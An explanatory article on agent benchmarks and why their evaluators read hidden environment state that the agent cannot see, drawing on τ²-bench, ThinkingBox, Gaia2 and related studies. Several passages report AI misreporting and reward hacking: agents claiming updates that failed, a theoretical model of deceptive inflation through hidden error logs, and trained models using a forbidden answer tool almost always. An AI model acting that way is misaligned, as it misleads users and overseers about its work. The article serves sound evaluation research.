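# Why agent benchmarks give the evaluator tools that the agent does not have

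## What an agent benchmark contains, and who can see what

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that lets it call tools, such as functions that look up a record, send an email, edit a file or run a command. The program returns each tool's output to the model, the model chooses the next step, and this repeats until the agent stops. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks plus a method for deciding after each attempt whether the agent did the task. Developers use benchmarks to compare models and find where agents fail. They also train agents on them, because a pass or fail result can serve as a reward.

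An answer key is enough to grade a quiz question. But most of an agent's work happens outside its answer, so the benchmark has to check, for example, whether a booking was changed or a refund went through. Many benchmarks do this with functions that the agent cannot call.

### The parts of a benchmark

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a Microsoft system for testing agents on business tasks. Each of its 507 tasks consists of starting records, a user's goal, a set of tools, instructions for a simulated user, and hidden checks. Most agent benchmarks have similar parts, though the names vary and many have no simulated user.

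The *environment* is the software in which the agent acts. It may be a real application or, as in ThinkingBox, an imitation with invented customers. If a task involves conversation, a second language model, called the *simulated user*, usually plays the customer. The *harness* is the software that starts the environment, runs the agent and then calls the *evaluator*. The evaluator decides whether the run passes, and may be test code, a language model acting as judge, or a person. It is also called a grader, verifier or oracle.

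The *environment state* is everything the environment stores at a given moment, such as database rows, files and settings. The agent sees only part of this state, through *observations*, which are the replies to its tool calls (including error messages) and the user's messages. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which only the party that called a tool sees the reply. The rest of the environment state is *hidden state*, meaning records that the agent has not looked up or that none of its tools can show. Formal treatments model this as a decision problem under partial observation.

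The *transcript* is the record of a run, with every message, tool call and tool reply in order. It can differ from the state on whether the task was done. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends a run by telling the customer that the flight is booked. Anthropic uses the term "outcome" for whether the database now holds a reservation.

### Three groups of functions

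*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes a set of tasks about customers whose phones have stopped working. The functions in these tasks fall into three groups. *Agent tools* are functions that the tested agent may call, such as those that look up the customer's account or enable roaming on a line. *User tools* are functions that only the simulated user may call. They operate the customer's simulated phone, so to get airplane mode turned off, the agent has to ask the customer to do it. *Evaluation-only tools* are functions that only the benchmark's own code may call. One creates the fault by turning on airplane mode before the conversation starts. Another, `assert_service_status("connected")`, checks at the end whether the phone has service.

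Barres and colleagues allow the set-up and checking functions to be any functions that operate on the databases, but they require every step of the *gold solution*, the reference sequence of actions that solves the task, to use an agent tool or a user tool. This ensures that the agent and the customer can complete the task with their own tools, even though the benchmark's code has unrestricted access to the environment. Not every benchmark has all three groups. ThinkingBox has no user tools, so its simulated user can only talk.

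Evaluation-only tools do several jobs, described here roughly in the order they occur in a run. An *initialise* function loads the starting records. A *snapshot* function copies the state, or the changes to it, usually after the agent has stopped. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes snapshots across files, calendars, reminders, notes and email. Before accepting a task, it also builds the task's environment twice and compares the copies to make sure that every run will start the same way.

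An *assertion* function tests a single condition, such as whether a ticket is closed. A *compare* function checks the whole final state against an expected one, so it also detects unrequested changes. A *reset* function restores or destroys the environment so that nothing carries over to the next run. Li and colleagues warn that success rates over repeated attempts become unreliable if two attempts at a task share database rows or leftover side effects.

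### A request for a quiet room

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a slightly simplified version of a ThinkingBox task in which a hotel guest wants a quiet room. At the start, the booking has an empty list of special requests and a support ticket is open. At the end, the list should contain "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines", and the ticket should have the status "solved" and the resolution "modification-completed".

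The harness first starts a fresh copy of the server that holds the hotel's records and tools. It calls the function `__reserved__init` to load the starting records and gives the agent a list of permitted tools. The guest's opening message mentions only an upcoming booking and a quiet room. The booking reference and the detail about elevators and ice machines are in a private note for the simulated user, who shares them only when the agent asks.

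Li and colleagues print a complete run of this task by GPT-5.4. The agent first searched the hotel's policies twice and learned that the hotel grants quiet rooms free of charge but does not guarantee them. It asked the guest for the booking reference and email address, then used them to look up the booking, the guest's profile, the guest's support account and any related tickets. It found the empty list, the open ticket, and a profile describing a light sleeper who prefers rooms away from elevators. It then wrote "quiet room" into the booking's special requests and marked the ticket solved with the right resolution. Finally, it told the guest that the request was on the booking and that the hotel would do its best.

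The agent had only those eight calls and their replies, the policy instructions and the guest's messages to work from. It could not see the expected end state or the test code. Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox*, the documentation for a public adapter to the system, lists what stays inside the environment: the user's private note, the initial state, the source of the assertions, the recorded effects and the workings of the grading. An agent can discover tools, call them and send messages.

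After the conversation ends, the harness calls `__reserved__geteffects` to fetch the current records. The test code computes a hash of the database, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data it covers changes, and compares it with the hash of the expected state. A judge model then decides, yes or no, whether the final message tells the guest that the room is subject to availability. Finally, `__reserved__teardown` ends the session. The agent sees none of these three reserved functions. Because every run starts from the same records and only the agent can change them, any difference at the end is due to the agent.

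GPT-5.4's run passed. Microsoft's account begins with a run that should fail. The agent collects the booking reference, checks the reservation and says it has added the request, but the list of special requests is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in. In a hypothetical third run, the agent adds the request and closes the ticket correctly, but also closes another guest's open ticket. Four possible evaluators would treat the three runs as follows.

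| Run | Reads only the final message | Looks for the two update calls | Asserts conditions on this booking and ticket | Compares the whole database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Done properly | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Claimed but not done | pass (wrongly) | fail | fail | fail |
| Done, but another guest's ticket closed too | pass (wrongly) | pass (wrongly) | pass (wrongly) | fail |

### Judging messages, calls and state

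An evaluator that reads only the final message has to rely on the agent's account of what happened, and the three runs could end with the same sentence to the guest.

Calls are better evidence, but an evaluator has to decide how strictly to match them. Microsoft gives the example of a test that requires exactly four calls in a fixed order: get the booking, get the profile, modify the booking, update the ticket. GPT-5.4 did the task properly but made eight calls, so the test would have wrongly failed it, which is called a *false fail*. An evaluator that only checks whether the necessary calls were made may instead pass an agent that didn't do the task, a *false pass*, because a call can have no effect. Li and colleagues document such a case at a fictional bank, where an employee with read-only access to an internal application asked for write access. The agent called the function that grants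 access, received an error because the employee already had some kind of access, and told him that it had updated his access.

Checking the state deals with all of this if the check is wide enough. Assertions about the guest's own booking and ticket don't cover the other guest's ticket, and only the comparison of the whole database reveals that change. But the state does not record what the agent told the guest, which is why Microsoft's version of the task adds the question about availability. Only 30 of the 507 ThinkingBox tasks have a check of that kind. On the other 477, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can make the right changes, misreport them to the user and still pass. Looking up a stranger's profile also leaves the database unchanged, and Keren and colleagues note that a check on the final state does not measure how efficiently the agent got there.

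Li and colleagues measured how often weaker kinds of evidence would mislead an evaluator. They examined 79,853 runs by 12 models that had failed ThinkingBox's checks. In 84.86% of these runs, the agent had ended the conversation cleanly, with a closing message and no open question. In 80.88%, it had also called at least one tool that can change records, and in 67.24% the last tool reply contained no explicit error either. The database comparison found unwanted extra changes in 43.30% of the failed runs. These criteria are crude stand-ins for a weaker evaluator because none involves reading what the closing message says, and a careful reader of the transcripts would catch some of the failures. The analysis also assumes that the database check is correct, so it cannot measure how many good runs the check rejected.

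### Two views of one task

In the quiet-room example, the evaluator needs the wider view because it has to check the other guest's ticket, which an agent doing the job properly has no reason to open. Giving the agent the same view would spoil the test, because it would reveal the expected state, which is the solution. For this reason, Liang and colleagues withhold the target state, the scoring rubric and the verifying program from the agent.

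In the same example, the evaluator can check for a detail that the agent has not seen. GPT-5.4 wrote "quiet room" and passed, so the task as Li and colleagues ran it evidently accepts the short form. The same run would fail under the assertions that Microsoft prints, which require the longer phrase about elevators and ice machines. It is debatable whether that would be fair. The agent could have learned the detail by asking, as a good hotel clerk might, but nothing in the guest's opening message suggests that there is more to find out, and the profile mentions elevators but not ice machines. An agent that did ask, and then wrote the phrase with a comma after "room", would also fail.

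Anthropic advises that "everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description". *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets a stricter standard with two conditions: an agent should succeed at a task exactly when it has the ability the task is meant to measure, and it should pass exactly when it has succeeded. An evaluator that sees too little violates the second condition. Extra access can fix this, but the evaluator may still fail good work. An explanation of evaluation-only tools therefore has to cover both why the evaluator needs access that the agent lacks and what goes wrong when it uses that access to check something the agent could not see, could not do or had no way of knowing it should do.

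## The theoretical case for an evaluator that sees more than the agent

### The decision model

Barres and colleagues describe τ²-bench formally as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), a standard model of several players acting in one world that none of them sees in full. The players here are the agent and the simulated user. The main parts of the model are:

- *States.* The state space is `S = S_world ⊗ S_history`. The world component holds the agent's database (customer records) and the user's database (the phone). The history component logs every action, observation and message so far.
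- *Actions.* In each turn one player acts, either by calling one of its own tools or by sending a message.
- *Observations.* The user, like the agent, sees only its own tool replies and the other player's messages.
- *Transition function.* `T: S × A → S × O` takes the current state and an action, and gives the next state and an observation.
- *Reward.* `R: S → [0, 1]` assigns a score to a state.

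Two further parts cover the messages that the players can send and their instructions, including the policy that the agent must follow.

When the agent enables roaming on a customer's line, for example, the transition function updates the line's record, allows the phone to roam, adds the tool call to the history and returns a reply to the agent. The phone's status has changed, but the agent can only find out by asking the customer.

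The reward depends on the state, not on anyone's observations, so success can depend on facts that neither player has seen. Because the state includes the history, the reward can also cover required actions that the database does not record, such as asking for the customer's consent before changing a plan. τ²-bench allows checks of this kind, such as whether "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue", although its telecom tasks use only assertions about the world.

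### Identical transcripts, different outcomes

An evaluator that reads only the transcript has part of the run's history and no access to the state of the environment. Suppose two runs produce identical transcripts, but the booking record exists at the end of only one. The runs deserve different verdicts, but the evaluator receives the same input both times, so any fixed rule must misjudge one of them. A better judge model would not help, because nothing in the transcript distinguishes the two runs.

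Let p be the share of all runs producing this transcript that deserve a pass. An evaluator that passes all of these runs is wrong on a share 1 − p of them, and one that fails them all is wrong on a share p. An evaluator that passes each run at random with probability q has an expected error of q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which lies between those two values. The expected error on these runs is therefore at least min(p, 1 − p), whatever the evaluator does.

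Suppose 100 runs have identical transcripts, and in 20 of them the agent failed to write the record. Then p is 0.8 and the minimum error is 20%.

| Rule | False passes | False fails | Wrong verdicts | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass every run | 20 | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| Fail every run | 0 | 80 | 80 | 0% |
| Pass 80 runs chosen at random (expected values) | 16 | 16 | 32 | 80% |
| Look up the record | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% |

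Passing every run is the best a transcript reader can do, but it hides the failures. A second agent that wrote the record in all 100 runs would get the same score. Passing a random 80 runs gives the right success rate, but the evaluator would have to know that rate already, and it would still misjudge about 32 runs. None of the three blind rules would work as a training reward either, because a run that writes the record gets no more reward on average than one that doesn't.

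Across a whole benchmark, the minimum error is the average of min(p, 1 − p) over all transcripts, weighted by how often each occurs. It is zero if every transcript determines the outcome, for example because the agent always reads the record back and the tool returns it accurately. If the tools are deterministic, an evaluator could also compute the final state by replaying the agent's calls on a copy of the starting records. But this requires the hidden records and the tools' code, which together amount to access to the state. The argument therefore applies only where the tool replies don't determine the outcome.

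*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) creates such cases on purpose. In 12 of its 24 tasks, the first call of a necessary operation, such as submitting a refund, returns a status like "pending" and a message that the result is not yet confirmed. The benchmark runs each task in two hidden worlds, one where the operation took effect and one where it did not. Everything the agent can observe up to and including this reply is the same in both worlds, which automated tests check by comparing the complete histories. If the agent stops there and tells the customer that the refund is on its way, the two runs can leave identical transcripts.

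The same bound applies to an evaluator with a partial view of the state. *VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write evaluators for existing benchmark tasks. Each evaluator is a program that receives a read-only view of the final state, and the method covers only tasks whose success is visible in that view. For three of 21 tasks on PostgreSQL, a database system, the view did not adequately show the conditions for success, and these tasks ended up without an evaluator.

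Wider access removes the bound, but the evaluator still has to use it well. *Claw-Eval* (2026), an agent benchmark that combines fixed rules with a judge model, tested a judge that read the full transcript and the grading code. The judge missed 12 of 27 safety violations, and it missed the same 12 when it also had the server's complete audit logs. The benchmark therefore uses a fixed rule for every criterion that allows one, and the judge model only for the rest.

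### What training does with the gap

If an evaluator's verdicts serve as a training reward, the agent adapts to them, including to whatever the evaluator cannot see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of AI behaviours and training favours the kind they prefer.

In the model, the AI sees the whole state but the person sees only observations, such as a log. The person uses these to form a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the sequences of states that might have occurred, and estimates the value of each behaviour as its average under that belief. The person's choices are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the person prefers one behaviour to another with probability σ(β × the difference in estimated value), where σ is the logistic function and β reflects how reliably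 the person picks the behaviour that seems better. The main theorem also assumes that a given state always produces the same observation. The training algorithm treats the person's choices as if the person had seen the whole state.

Let G be the true value of a run and `G_obs` the value that the person estimates. Averaged over the runs of a policy (a rule for choosing actions), these become J and `J_obs`. Lang and colleagues show that RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours policies that maximise `J_obs` instead of J. They call max(0, `G_obs` − G) the overestimation of a run and max(0, G − `G_obs`) its underestimation, and define two ways in which a policy can go wrong relative to a reference policy:

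- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has higher average overestimation and a higher `J_obs`. It looks better partly because the person overrates it more.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has lower average underestimation but a lower J. It gives up real value to make a good impression, like a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting documenting last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

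The theorem applies when the best-looking policy is not truly the best and the truly best policy does not look best. The best-looking policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one. For any policy, `J_obs` − J equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The best-looking policy has the higher `J_obs` and the lower J, so this difference is larger for it, which requires higher overestimation, lower underestimation or both.

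In one example, an AI installs graphics software while the person sees only a log. The AI can add `2>/dev/null` to a command, which discards error messages. If the installation then fails, the log looks the same as if the AI had never attempted it. Unless the person is suspicious enough of an empty log, training favours hiding the errors. In another example, a successful package installation produces no output. If the person is too suspicious of silence, the AI learns to print long logs that the person doesn't want to read.

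The result also applies to a benchmark that trains agents on verdicts from transcripts, with the evaluator's score replacing the person's estimate. It holds even for an agent that sees only tool replies, because the arithmetic does not depend on the AI seeing the whole state. If the evaluator reads the relevant state and scores it correctly, `G_obs` equals G and both problems disappear.

The theorem does not show how large the effect is in practice. Lang and colleagues' experiments use toy problems with a simulated person, and they acknowledge that real people neither choose by this rule nor hold beliefs about whole sequences of states. One exception they describe is an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how the AI behaves and so would give correct feedback on average without observing anything, much like the evaluator in the table that already knew the success rate.

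A training algorithm can sometimes correct for what the person cannot see if it knows the person's beliefs. In four small test cases, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that knew the person's beliefs found it in three, once by luck. But Lang and colleagues also prove that knowing the beliefs may not be enough, because the feedback determines the true values only up to a constant and up to any change that averages to zero under every belief the person might form. In the graphics example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the AI suppressed errors, so the feedback determines only an average value for the two cases, not how much the person minds the suppression.

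Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, extend this work by replacing beliefs about whole sequences of states with beliefs about features of a run, such as whether a robot hand grasped a ball. The ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs, taken over all observations, linearly cover the combinations of features that can occur. An approximate model of the beliefs can also be enough if it can represent everything the true one can. The work is theoretical, and its proposal for building such models from existing AI systems is preliminary. The designer of a simulated benchmark can avoid the problem more easily, because the environment is the designer's own software and the evaluator can read its state.

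*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem as an inequality, Δ(π′) − Δ(π*) ≥ J(π*) − J(π′), where Δ is the evaluation error `J_obs` − J, π* is a truly best policy and π′ is a policy that looks best but isn't. For example, if an agent that succeeds in 60% of runs looks at least as good as one that succeeds in 80%, the evaluator must be overrating the first by at least 20 percentage points more than the second.

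They also trained three small language models to answer questions by searching, and gave them a forbidden tool with access to the correct answers. Before training, the models used this tool on fewer than 1% of questions. After training for task success alone, the models used it on at least 99.7%.

### What the agent must be able to find out

An evaluator that sees more than the agent can require results that the agent has no way to achieve. A fair task must therefore meet a solvability condition, which is that some strategy can reach a passing state using only the agent's own tools and observations. A strategy is a rule that chooses each action from what the agent has received so far. Because it cannot depend on hidden facts, it must work in every possible state of the environment that fits the agent's observations.

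Zhu and colleagues meet this condition by giving the agent a permitted way to find out what happened, such as a tool that lists the refunds on an order. An agent that checks first, and resubmits the refund only if it is missing, passes whether or not the first refund went through.

Without that tool, the task would break the condition. Suppose the evaluator requires exactly one refund, and after the reply "pending" the agent can only submit again or stop. Submitting again creates a duplicate if the first call worked, and stopping leaves the customer without a refund if it didn't. Like the evaluator that reads only transcripts, the agent sees the same history in both cases, even though they call for different decisions. If the two cases are equally likely, no strategy can pass more than half of the runs on average. Every verdict would be correct about the state, but the developer would learn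 nothing about the agent's ability from the failures.

This is possible even when a gold solution exists. Each of the two worlds has a correct sequence of actions that uses only the agent's tools. A rule like τ²-bench's, that gold solutions may use only agent and user tools, ensures that the right actions are available, but not that the agent can identify them. The quiet-room task has a similar gap if the evaluator accepts only the exact phrase.

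The condition also depends on what counts as an observation. *EnvOS* (2026), a framework for auditing agents that operate computers, distinguishes the application's state, the server's response and the information that reached the agent. A server log may show that the server returned a page with the location of an event, but this doesn't prove that the page reached the agent. An evaluator that relies on the log could blame the agent for ignoring a location it never received.

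Expected results may even change during a run, as long as the agent can learn of the change. In one version of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, the agent starts with outdated information, such as an old expense limit, and an answer based on it fails. During the run, one of the agent's tool calls returns a notice of the correction and the location of the current version.

Agents often fail these tasks even though the tasks are solvable. Zhu and colleagues tested 15 models with openly available weights on the tasks with ambiguous replies. The models completed 67 of 180 runs when the operation had taken effect, but only 14 of 180 when it had not. With a clear reply, they completed 70 of 180. In 235 of the 310 runs in which the ambiguous reply appeared, the agent did not successfully check the relevant state or retry the operation. Counting the resulting failures against the agents is fair because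 they had a tool for checking. The benchmark needs both cases because, if the operation always took effect, an agent that never checked anything could do nearly as well as with clear replies.

### Users who see only the conversation

Customers often discover the outcome after the conversation, as the hotel guest does at check-in. This is a reason to let the evaluator check the database, though a critic might object that real customers see no more than the transcript, and usually less, so they would not apply that standard.

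Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured how much this changes people's opinions. They recruited 200 people to shop, with a chatbot's help, for a product with a required feature, such as 8K resolution. The participants could not see the features and had to ask. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and the participants gave a second rating. The study used two chatbots, both trained on feedback from a language model standing in for customers. The language model gave feedback on one chatbot straight after the conversation, and on the other after a simulation of what happened next.

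| Chatbot trained on | First rating (of 5) | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

True utility is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that lacks the feature, and positive for buying one that has it, up to 1 for the cheapest. So people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback would, on average, have been better off buying nothing, yet they initially rated it about as highly as the other chatbot. An evaluator that saw only what they saw of the conversation would have made the same mistake.

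The objection is partly right. If a benchmark is meant to measure how clear or polite an agent is, the conversation is the right evidence. The database is also only a proxy for what the customer cares about, since correctly recording a request for a quiet room does not guarantee a quiet night.

The agent's own view also matters when judging honesty. If a tool wrongly reports that a refund went through and the agent passes this on, the task has failed but the agent has not lied. Zhu and colleagues score the agent's report separately from the result and require it to be supported by observations the agent received. In their code-repair task, an agent fails this evidence check if it never ran the tests on the version it submitted, even if that version passes them all.

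### Correct results reached in the wrong way

Evaluators that check only the final state can miss cases where an agent reached the right result by a route that it should not have taken. The models that learned to look up answers with a forbidden tool are an extreme case. Zhu and colleagues found a milder one when they compared two implementations of their scoring. In one run, an agent changed an entry that it was not allowed to touch, then changed it back in the next step. The implementation that compared only final states missed this.

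This is the indistinguishability argument with the roles of transcript and world reversed. Two runs can end with the same database but deserve different verdicts because their histories differ, and an evaluator that reads only the database cannot judge both correctly. The objection therefore applies to checking only the final state of the world, not to giving the evaluator more access. A reward defined on the full state of τ²-bench can take both the database and the history into account.

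Zhu and colleagues give separate verdicts on the goal, the process and the evidence for the agent's report. All three verdicts applied to 276 of the runs that reached the goal. Of these, three broke a process rule and another eight lacked evidence, so checking the goal alone would have wrongly passed 4% of them. For the models trained with the forbidden tool, the same check would have wrongly passed nearly every run that reached the goal. The rates probably differ because those models had an easy shortcut and were rewarded for taking it, while Zhu and colleagues tested existing models without training them on the tasks.

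The results are more even for harmful behaviour. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, compared a judge that read the transcript with one that could inspect the final state but not the transcript. Of 127 harmful runs, both judges caught 66, only the state judge caught 33, only the transcript judge caught 10, and neither caught 18. In eight of the ten runs that only the transcript judge caught, the agent did harm by complying with an instruction but left the world unchanged.

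Some of the runs that both judges missed show the limits of checking the state only once, at the end. In one, the agent had deleted files, and the state judge could not tell them from files that had never existed. A snapshot from before the run would have shown that they had existed. In another, the harmful effect had not yet appeared when the judge checked. A third judge with access to both the transcript and the state caught these two runs, although it missed more harm overall than the judge that had only the state.

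## How simulated environments divide the tools

The designers of a simulated environment write its database, tools and evaluator, so they can decide which functions each party gets. τ-bench, τ²-bench, Gaia2, ToolSandbox and AppWorld all give the evaluator information that the agent's tools don't provide. They differ in what the evaluator reads, when it reads it and how closely the result has to match. The papers that introduce these benchmarks explain the designers' choices, but finding out how well those choices work takes separate experiments and audits.

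### Comparing two databases

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of τ²-bench, tests agents on customer service for a shop and an airline. For the shop, the agent has seven tools that change the database and eight that do not. The database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and neither the agent nor the simulated user can see it directly.

In each task, the agent never sees the simulated user's instructions or the gold solution, which lists the calls needed to change the database. In one task, a customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Under her instructions, if she has to choose, she prefers whichever option saves her more money but wants to know both amounts. The gold solution is a single call, `return_delivered_order_items`,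 with the order, the water bottle and a payment method as its arguments. The agent must also tell her the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

The evaluation runs after the simulated user ends the conversation:

1. The harness keeps the database as the agent left it.
2. It loads a fresh copy of the starting database and runs the gold solution on it. The tools are deterministic, so this always produces the same expected state.
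3. It compares the two databases. The score `r_action` is 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise.
4. It searches the agent's messages for the required figures. The score `r_output` is 1 if all of them appear and 0 otherwise.

The reward is `r_action × r_output`, so a run passes only if it meets both conditions. The agent can look up records in any order and as often as it likes, so, as Keren and colleagues point out, many different runs can be correct. Storing the expected result as a list of calls instead of a finished database has the added benefit of showing that the agent's own tools can produce that result.

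An exact comparison is fair only if the task has a single correct outcome. If the instructions don't say how a customer wants to pay, for example, the simulated user may choose differently between runs, and a good agent would produce different databases. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote instructions for each task, had a GPT-4 agent attempt it, read the transcript, removed any ambiguity they found and ran the task again. They also ran each shop task more than 40 times and inspected the ones the agent rarely or never solved. They describe this as accepting slow annotation in exchange for fast evaluation.

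The tools enforce only some of the company's rules. They return an error if the agent enters a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. But when the agent books a flight and enters the number of bags the customer must pay for, the tool accepts a wrong number, even though the policy sets baggage allowances by membership and cabin class. The mistake then shows up in the database comparison. If the tools blocked every mistake, the benchmark could not test whether the agent follows the policy.

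Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a run can pass without being fully correct. The policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before a return, but the database ends up the same whether or not the agent asks. The evaluator also checks messages only for the right figures, so an agent that told Mei the right two amounts but swapped them would pass.

### Three kinds of function for each fault

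Barres and colleagues kept the database comparison available in τ²-bench, but used a program to assemble the telecom tasks from small parts. These tasks are about customers with broken phone service. Assembling them this way saves manual work and lets the designers check every task automatically.

Each part, called a subtask, covers one fault. It lists the initialisation functions that create the fault, the solution functions that repair it and the assertion functions that check the result. For the airplane-mode fault, these are `set_airplane_mode(True)`, `toggle_airplane_mode()` and `assert_service_status("connected")`. Only the solution functions have to be agent or user tools.

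The benchmark's own code could repair the phone with `set_airplane_mode(False)`. If the gold solution could use that call, it would work even if the designers had forgotten to give the customer a way to turn airplane mode off. Every agent would then fail a task that looked solvable. Because the gold solution has to use `toggle_airplane_mode()` instead, the designers discover a missing tool when they build the task.

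A program combines subtasks into a full task. It sorts them into groups of alternative or mutually exclusive subtasks, picks at most one from each group, and joins the chosen subtasks' lists of calls. The 15 groups produce 2,285 tasks, from which Barres and colleagues drew a balanced sample of 114. Each sampled task has two to nine subtasks and needs up to 12 actions.

An automatic check then runs the initialisation functions, followed by the solution functions, and tests whether all assertions hold. It also confirms that the task stays unsolved until every solution function has run. Suppose a customer is abroad and the task combines two faults, airplane mode and no roaming on the line. The check would go as follows.

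| Calls so far | Phone has service | Mobile data works | Required verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both initialisation functions | no | no | unsolved |
| Then `toggle_airplane_mode()`, a user tool | yes | no | unsolved |
| Then `enable_roaming(...)`, an agent tool | yes | yes | solved |

If the first row already counted as solved, an agent that did nothing would pass. If the second row counted as solved, either the roaming step would be unnecessary or the assertions would be failing to detect the roaming fault. If the last row still counted as unsolved, the gold solution would not work.

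The check shows that the right actions are available, but not that an agent could find the faults. It also doesn't test whether the evaluator would catch damage elsewhere, such as a change to another customer's line, which the assertions may not cover. Comparing the whole database would catch that change, but it could also fail a run that ends with a working phone, because a customer who tried a few settings while looking for the fault may have left the phone slightly different from the expected state.

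The agent has six tools that change the company's records and seven that read them, but none that operate the phone. The simulated user has 15 tools that change the phone and 15 that read it. The airplane-mode task starts with the customer complaining that the phone doesn't work. The agent can look up the customer's line, but to find the fault it has to ask a question, such as whether airplane mode is on. The simulated user checks the phone with a tool and reports the result. If the agent then asks the customer to turn airplane mode off, the simulated user calls `toggle_airplane_mode()`. After the conversation, the harness calls the assertion function on the phone's database.

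The user tools give the customer real control over the phone, but Barres and colleagues wanted the customer to still need the agent. The tools return only information that a person could read off a phone, and the simulated user is supposed to use them only when the agent asks.

The tools also make the simulated user more reliable, because its answers about the phone come from a database instead of being made up. Annotators reviewed conversations by hand and found mistakes by the simulated user in 16% of telecom conversations, compared with 40% for the shop and 47% for the airline. Mistakes that made the task impossible, so that the agent was not at fault for failing, occurred in 6%, 12% and 13% respectively. The comparison covers only 50 to 100 conversations per domain, and the tasks differ in other ways, so the tools may not account for the whole difference.

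### Matching every change the agent makes

In τ-bench and τ²-bench, nothing happens unless the agent or the customer acts. *ARE* (Andrews, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta platform for environments that also change by themselves. The paper's benchmark, Gaia2, runs on this platform and simulates a smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools. It has 800 scenarios written by people and another 320 that are modified versions. While the agent works, a clock runs, friends reply to messages and drivers cancel rides.

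In ARE, each app is a Python class, and labels above each function determine whether the agent, the user, or the environment may call it. In an example messaging app, `send_message` and `read_message` carry the labels for both the agent and the user. The function `add_message_to_user`, which makes a message arrive from someone else, carries only the environment label. The platform uses such functions to fill the apps with data before a run and to make events happen during it. Some functions can also be available to the user but not the agent, for example because they are sensitive.

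A second label marks a function as *read* if it only returns information and *write* if it changes an app's data. The evaluator checks writes and ignores reads, so it could miss a change made by a write function mislabeled as *read*.

What the agent learns about events depends on a third setting. Notifications are the only information that reaches the agent without a tool call, and they come at three levels:

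- *Low*: only messages from the user.
- *Medium*, the default in Gaia2: also events that typically follow from the agent's actions, such as email replies and cancelled orders.
- *High*: all events, including new products in the shop.

Even without a notification, an agent may be able to discover an event by opening the relevant app. For example, one Gaia2 request is to buy red running shoes as soon as they are available in size 6. A new item in the shop triggers a notification only at the high notification level, so under the default setting the agent would have to keep checking the shop. This is fair as long as the agent can check, but the setting changes which skill the task measures.

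To evaluate a run, ARE compares the agent's writes with the *oracle actions*, which are the smallest set of writes that solves the scenario, as written down by an annotator. The annotator also records which actions must come before others. Suppose the user asks the agent to message two colleagues about who is ordering a cab, and to order one if nobody has replied after three minutes. The evaluator would proceed as follows:

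1. *Count.* The agent must have used each write tool exactly as often as the oracle actions do. A third message to a colleague, or a second cab, means failure.
2. *Hard checks.* Some arguments must match exactly, such as the recipient of each message.
3. *Soft checks.* For free text, such as the wording of the messages, a language model judges whether the agent's version is equivalent to the annotator's.
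4. *Causality.* The agent must have sent both messages before ordering the cab, but it can send them in either order.
5. *Timing.* The cab order must come at the right time after the messages. Gaia2 allows 5 seconds too early and 25 seconds too late, so the order has to come between 175 and 205 seconds after them.

The run passes if every oracle action has a match. Sending a message to the user also counts as a write, so the evaluator checks what the agent reported as well as what it did, unlike the evaluator in most ThinkingBox tasks. In Gaia2's search scenarios, the final message is the only write and the only thing the evaluator checks.

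When a scenario has several turns, the evaluator normally runs after each one, and the next turn starts only if the agent has passed so far. A later event may depend on what the agent did. If a friend is to reply to the agent's email, for instance, the harness needs the identifier of the email the agent sent, which it gets from the evaluator's matches. If the evaluator wrongly fails the agent in the first turn, the whole run ends. In the test scenarios, whose oracle actions are withheld, the next turn starts regardless of what the agent has done.

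Andrews and colleagues give two reasons for checking each write instead of comparing final states. The first is control. An agent that puts a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrects it leaves the same calendar as one that gets it right immediately, and a developer concerned about safety may want to tell them apart. The second is that people find a sequence of actions easier to read and write than a list of differences between two databases. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, add that checking each write scales better and helps training, because it shows which action was wrong. However, they tested it against a language model judging alone, which agreed with human labels far less often, and did not test a final-state check.

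The method also suits a changing environment. Some Gaia2 scenarios add irrelevant events, such as incoming spam. These change the database but not the agent's writes, so the same oracle actions still work.

An agent that corrects its own mistake should pass or fail depending on the mistake. A calendar event that was wrong for a few seconds harms nobody, but a message to the wrong person cannot be taken back. Gaia2's evaluator fails the agent in both cases because the extra writes change the write count.

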